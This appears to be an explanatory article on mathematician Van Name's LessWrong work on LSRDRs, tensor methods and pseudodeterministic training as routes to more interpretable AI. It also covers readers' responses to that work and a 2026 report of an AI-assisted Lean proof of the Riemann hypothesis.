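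For Van Name's matroid, it took 1,958 steps. After 342, the 68 bases had become eight sets, including {4, 5} and {1, 8, 9}. The original is the only collection in the cycle that forms the bases of a matroid, so the eight sets determine it. Van Name later applied rowmotion to a matroid from a 1975 paper by the computer scientist Donald Knuth and reduced it to nine sets after 10,835 steps.

Van Name called the first result "somewhat satisfactory" and warned that it would not carry over to neural networks. The eight sets are a shorter description, but they don't explain why the search arrived at this matroid, and recovering the bases from them takes hundreds of poorly understood steps. Still, the note contains an idea also found throughout the later posts, that a learned object becomes easier to interpret when it has an exact mathematical description.

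In July 2023, after being active on LessWrong for much of the year, Van Name (2023) posted an introduction in one of the site's open threads. "I have a Ph.D. in Mathematics, and I am a cryptocurrency creator", Van Name wrote, before giving the formula for an LSRDR and explaining that it came from testing AES and small block ciphers. Van Name now aimed to interpret existing machine learning models and to produce models that were easier to interpret.

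Van Name hoped that LSRDRs and similar constructions could make AI safer, but acknowledged that they could not replace neural networks. This limitation was also one reason they did not seem directly dangerous to Van Name. When another user asked about using cryptanalysis to check the quality of machine learning products, Van Name was sure that LSRDRs could help but thought it was too early to say much about how best to use them.

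Van Name continued the cipher project after taking up machine learning, and in a later post described work on new models as related to the investigation of cryptographic functions for the cryptocurrency.

### Tensors and vanishing traces

In August 2023 Van Name extended the method to tensors, which are arrays of numbers that, unlike matrices, can have more than two dimensions. Van Name treats a tensor as a polynomial in which the order of multiplication matters, so x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are different terms. Every term has the same number of factors, called the degree. With 10 variables and degree 5, the polynomial can have 100,000 coefficients.

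The method replaces each variable xᵢ with a d-by-d matrix Aᵢ, which turns the whole polynomial p into a matrix too. It then looks for matrices that make the following quantity as large as possible, where n is the degree and the bar means replacing each entry with its complex conjugate:

ρ(p(A₁, …, Aᵣ))^(1/n) / √ρ(A₁⊗Ā₁ + … + Aᵣ⊗Āᵣ)

The numerator is larger for matrices that give the polynomial a large spectral radius, and the denominator offsets any increase that comes merely from larger entries. In the example with 100,000 coefficients, ten 4-by-4 matrices would contain only 160 numbers. For degree 2 the method adds nothing to the existing theory of matrices, so Van Name concentrated on degree 3 and above.

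Van Name ran the method on polynomials with random complex coefficients and looked at the trace of each resulting matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. He describes the trace as measuring how much a matrix maps vectors onto themselves. When he multiplied the matrices together, the trace of the product was often zero unless the number of factors was a multiple of the polynomial's degree. In this pattern, for degree 3, single matrices and products of two, four or five matrices have trace zero, but products of three or six need not.

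Van Name observed this in computer experiments but had not proved it, and he had no adequate explanation for it. The pattern would arise if the space had three parts and every matrix moved the first part into the second, the second into the third, and the third back into the first. A vector could then return to the part it started in only after a multiple of three steps, so all the other traces would be zero. The pattern can't occur in every case. For instance, if each matrix is a single number, its trace is that number, so the traces can be zero only if all the matrices are zero.

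Van Name took the zeros as a sign of good behaviour because such a regular pattern emerged from random polynomials, and argued that well-behaved systems should be easier to interpret. Repeated training also usually reached the same value of the quantity above, which Van Name took to mean that the result kept no random information from training. But two different sets of matrices can have the same value, so equal values alone don't establish this. The zero traces are better evidence of hidden structure, although they don't explain what the matrices reveal about a particular tensor.

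Van Name initially wrote in the post that the method worked poorly for tensors whose dimensions come from different spaces, such as an array indexed by people, films and dates. In October 2023, after repeating the experiments, he corrected this and reported that the method also worked well on random tensors of that kind.

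## What has Van Name argued about safer AI, and how have readers responded?

In the 2023 tensor experiments, Van Name took it as a good sign when repeated training reached the same value. That idea became central to Van Name's case for safer AI. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers, and two runs on the same data end with different weights. Anyone who studies the weights then has to work out which features come from the data and which come from the random starting numbers, so Van Name wants models whose features don't depend on those numbers.

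### One place for training to end

Pseudodeterministic training is Van Name's term for training that reaches the same model from any random starting point. Formally, the score that training maximises must have exactly one local optimum. The result then depends only on the data and the settings, and it is the best solution overall.

This is a stricter requirement than repeatability. An engineer can make a neural network's training repeatable by fixing the starting numbers, but the trained network will still partly reflect which numbers the engineer picked.

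One practical benefit would be easier unlearning, which means removing the influence of some of the training data. If training had a single optimum, deleting that data and continuing to train would leave the model exactly where it would have been without it. Van Name wrote that this would at least partly solve unlearning.

LSRDRs meet the definition only loosely. Rescaling the small matrices or changing their coordinates leaves the similarity unchanged, so separate runs can produce different matrices, though usually with the same underlying projection. Sometimes even the projection varies, as in the earlier example with two local optima, where about 30% of searches stop at the weaker one. Van Name suggests judging such cases by the probability that two separate runs agree, which is about 58% in that example.

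### Inherited symmetry

Van Name also argues that a unique solution is easier to study because it inherits the symmetry of its objective. Suppose a transformation g never changes a model's score. If M is the only best model, then g(M) must be M, because it has the same score.

The argument fails when the maximum isn't unique. The function −x² stays the same when x becomes −x, and so does its only maximum, at 0. The function −(x² − 1)² has the same symmetry but two maxima, at 1 and −1. A search has to end at one of them, and changing x to −x turns each into the other.

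Van Name proves the result for models borrowed from quantum theory. Such a model, E, turns one matrix X into another by the formula

E(X) = A₁XA₁* + … + AₙXAₙ*

where the star means flipping a matrix across its diagonal and taking complex conjugates. The training data are pairs of vectors (x, y). The score is the average of log(y*E(xx*)y) over all pairs, with the overall size of E fixed at 1. The number inside the logarithm is large when the model's output for x points strongly along y, and the logarithm heavily penalises any pair that the model misses. If the data contain (y, x) as often as (x, y), swapping the two sides changes nothing, and the unique best model must equal its own adjoint, the version of E that runs in the opposite direction.

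The proof assumes that the best model is unique. Van Name supports this assumption with experiments that repeatedly ran gradient ascent on randomly generated training pairs. When every run reached the same optimum, Van Name presumed that there was no other. The post doesn't give the number of runs or the size of the matrices.

Van Name reported failures only when using real numbers with n = 1. In that case, the score drops to minus infinity wherever the model gives zero for some training pair, forming barriers that gradient ascent can't cross. Complex numbers add room to go around them, much as removing a point splits a line in two but leaves a plane connected.

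For large n, there is a standard reason to expect a single optimum. If one model scores better than another, mixing a little of the better model into the worse one always improves it, so a search can't get stuck at the worse one. But a mixture can need more terms than either model alone, so this reasoning doesn't cover small n, where the experiments matter most.

### A theorem about word embeddings

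A word embedding turns each token of a text, such as a word, into numbers a model can work with, usually a vector. In a 2023 post, Van Name used d-by-d matrices instead, hoping a matrix would more neatly separate the meanings of a word that has several. Van Name later said of GPT that words stored as 64-by-64 matrices would be easier to deal with than vectors of length 4,096, although both hold the same number of entries.

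The method multiplies the tokens' matrices in the order of the text and takes the nth root of the product's spectral radius, where n is the length of the text. Training adjusts the matrices to make this value as large as possible, which rewards neighbouring tokens whose matrices fit together. To stop training from just making the matrices larger, Van Name requires the products f(a)f(a)*, where f(a) is the matrix for token a, to add up to the identity matrix. This constraint also spreads the matrices over all d dimensions.

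Van Name proves that if all n tokens are different and d is at most n, the score can't exceed √(d/n). For four tokens and 2-by-2 matrices, the limit is about 0.71. The requirement on the matrices means the squares of all their entries add up to d. The spectral radius of a product is at most the product of the matrices' sizes, and for a fixed sum of squares, this product of sizes is largest when the sizes are equal. Each size is then √(d/n), which is also the nth root of their product.

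The theorem also describes every embedding that reaches the limit. Each matrix acts on a single direction and maps it to the direction that the neighbouring matrix acts on. The last token connects back to the first, and the n directions are spread evenly enough to favour no part of the space.

However, many different embeddings fit this description. With four tokens in two dimensions, the directions can lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, which gives every token its own matrix. They can also lie at 0, 90, 0 and 90 degrees, so the first and third tokens share a matrix, as do the second and fourth. Both embeddings score 0.71. Nothing in the text favors either, so the result depends on where training starts. Van Name reports that repeated training often gives the same score, but here quite different models can have the same score.

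The theorem also can't show whether matrices separate a word's different meanings, because each token occurs only once. Van Name acknowledges that a similar proof for a realistic text is probably infeasible, and that word embeddings are only the first layer of a language system. The post reports no scores on real text.

### Computing an LSRDR without gradients

In 2025 Van Name described a second way to compute LSRDRs, besides gradient ascent, which is a general-purpose method people use when nothing better is available. Van Name argued that a problem that can also be solved another way has the kind of structure mathematicians can work with.

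The new method looks for the projection directly. It starts with a random projection and two random matrices, which should settle into the dominant eigenvectors of two operators built from the original matrices and the projection. Each round updates all three. Since the update leaves something that is no longer quite a projection, the method repairs it with the function

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³

A projection multiplies the directions it keeps by 1 and the others by 0, and f pushes numbers towards whichever of 0 and 1 is closer. Applying f repeatedly turns 0.8 into 0.896, 0.970 and then 0.997, and turns 0.2 into 0.104, 0.030 and then 0.003.

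Van Name reports that the process typically converges exponentially to a projection that depends on the size of each update and the number of repairs per round, but not on the random start. With unlimited repairs, the result is typically the same projection that gradient ascent finds.

The method can also find a projection when the small matrices contain too little information to determine one. For example, five 10-by-10 matrices contain 500 numbers, but describing how to obtain them from 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes two more matrices with 20,000 numbers in total. Many projections could produce the same small matrices, but the iteration usually settles on one.

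Agreement between two methods is good evidence that the projection is not an artifact of gradient ascent, but it doesn't show what the projection means. Van Name neither proved that the iteration always converges nor reported running times.

### How much the reported uses establish

Van Name says that LSRDRs can solve the clique problem "in the average case". The 2023 post *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction* presented them more cautiously, as one heuristic among many. Neither post gives test graphs or success rates, which would matter because even a simple greedy search usually finds a clique about half the size of the largest one in a random graph.

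Van Name also reports using LSRDRs to produce word embeddings and to study the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Related models measured the security of AES and solved classification problems with several layers. The exchanges where Van Name lists these uses include no accuracy figures or comparisons with other methods. Van Name did say, while training was still unfinished, that for small ciphers the measurements were consistent and the techniques worked better than neural networks.

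### From unique to understandable

Most current interpretability research studies existing neural networks. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find the neurons and circuits responsible for a given task, though AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that more than a decade of work has brought this goal close. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, one tool, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to separate overlapping features by rebuilding a network's internal activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* adds that large models have too many connections to trace completely, and that even a full chart would leave the logic of their arrangement unclear. Van Name's approach avoids random leftovers from the start, but he cannot use it to study the systems that people actually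 use.

The problem with a full chart also applies to pseudodeterministic models. Suppose someone scores any list of numbers by how close it is to the weights of a large neural network. This score has exactly one local optimum, the original weights, so training always finds them. The result is exactly as hard to understand as the network. Van Name could fairly reply that any randomness now comes from the data, but data such as human language is complicated, so a unique solution with thousands of parameters may be opaque even without random starting numbers.

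Uniqueness removes one source of confusion and lets researchers in different places study the same object. But in the graph experiments, Van Name's clearest success, describing the solution as a set of well-connected nodes explained much more than the fact that every run gave the same matrices.

The quantum models are linear, and Van Name acknowledges that neural networks can easily solve more sophisticated problems. Training can find a unique optimum only if the objective is fairly easy, so Van Name regards such models as interpretable rather than high-performing. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general belief that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, and treats it as an assumption open to challenge. Van Name expects a trade-off but hopes to make it more favourable.

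Training is another difficulty. Neural networks normally learn from small random batches of data, which add randomness at every step. Van Name says that this makes pseudodeterminism harder to achieve and that each update may need all the data, which would be very expensive for a large language model. Van Name has not managed to make pseudodeterministic versions of transformers, which current language models use, or of convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Van Name wrote about rebuilding AI on these principles, "I am not sure that it will all work". For now, Van Name suggests using pseudodeterministic models for narrow tasks or as the first few layers of an otherwise ordinary deep network.

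### Safer models in competition with stronger ones

In an early exchange on LessWrong, Van Name agreed that interpretability research can be risky, because understanding powerful models may help people make them more powerful. Van Name instead proposed developing safer models that are very different from the strongest ones, so that progress on the safer models would do little to improve the others. The safer models would be more limited but still useful.

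Another participant liked the idea but thought it would be slower than the direct route to powerful AI. They compared building it while others raced ahead to making a very safe campfire next to someone else's huge bonfire. They concluded that the plan needed worldwide monitoring and enforcement, and doubted that this was feasible.

Van Name replied that a worldwide ban on training or using unaligned systems was unlikely, and expected only "a usual level of regulation". Van Name hoped that spectral methods, which are based on eigenvalues, would become useful enough for AI groups to adopt, and wanted them to compete with neural networks at general tasks, or at least make up for some of the networks' weaknesses. This approach removes the need for a ban but conflicts with the original proposal, because limits would no longer keep the methods safe if they could compete with the strongest models.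 Their safety would depend on staying interpretable as they grew.

### Readers' responses

Readers who commented at length mostly wanted to know what the mathematics was for. Under the 2023 post on graphs, one noted that Van Name had an original research programme but apparently no paid research position, and asked for a summary of its aims and what feedback would help. In the comments on *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction*, Van Name explained how LSRDRs came out of Circcash, and was looking for investors in the coin and willing to consult on machine learning.

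A reader of the word-embedding post thought the idea could be "pretty cool" but found the post too dense to judge, and asked to see how five words would look on a chart, with an explanation of how to interpret it. Van Name thanked the reader and promised to keep the mathematical prerequisites in mind, but planned more posts at a similar technical level.

The 2025 post drew similar requests. A reader asked whether LSRDRs were meant to replace neural networks and wanted a comparison with a transformer's embedding, or at least a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The reader also had to guess what the acronym meant. Van Name replied with the arguments about randomness and symmetry, and suggested that a fair comparison should include ciphers and problems like finding cliques. The reader said this clarified a lot, and recommended putting the results before the mathematics.

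The same reader pointed to research on tensor networks, which are models built from connected arrays of numbers. In one study, the reader said, an interpretable tensor network had roughly matched neural networks on a harder version of MNIST. A test like that would have directly answered the question about performance. Van Name instead maintained that the existing results were reason enough to read the post, and declined to collaborate with people who had not read it.

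By then Van Name had long been frustrated with the site. In a note dated 4 August 2023, added to the introduction posted the month before, Van Name wrote that people there "really seem to dislike mathematics" and considered going elsewhere. Yet the reader who replied to that introduction had found spectral methods promising and wanted to see more.

Van Name later argued with another user about karma, the score a post or comment gets from readers' votes. Van Name took downvotes on mathematical posts as evidence of hostility to mathematics. The other user pointed out that the lowest-scoring post had a neutral score, with only three votes besides Van Name's own, and that readers might have found it hard to follow. The user preferred the post on graphs because it had an introduction and a summary. Van Name answered that the posts the user had looked at were short and contained no proofs, that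 the concepts were basic, and that so few votes showed how little karma was worth.

Three votes are far too few to show a general dislike of mathematics. They also can't show that the work is poor, since most people who skip a technical post never vote on it. Van Name kept posting through 2025 and 2026. The post on symmetry led to a more technical discussion, in which readers asked what the approach sacrificed and how Van Name had tested for a single optimum.

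### AI and the prime numbers

Van Name saw no evidence that large language models were "equipped to understand the structure behind prime numbers", in a discussion on *Black swans in AI safety*, probably in September or October 2023.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in Lean of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Understanding AI (November 2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that it was found with Claude, the company's language model. A computer checks every step of a proof written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified this one as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Van Name's remark was about the evidence available in 2023, but the doubt has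 not held up. Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Van Name was more optimistic about using transformers to study Laver-like algebras, which generalise Laver tables. Van Name had a way to turn each algebra into a sequence of polynomials, which an LSRDR could convert into matrices for a transformer to process. The transformer might then estimate how many algebras meet certain conditions, or predict whether an algebra comes from rank-into-rank embeddings. Another participant invited Van Name to email, but was committed to existing projects in number theory. The participant said collaboration would be more likely if the proposal fitted those projects.
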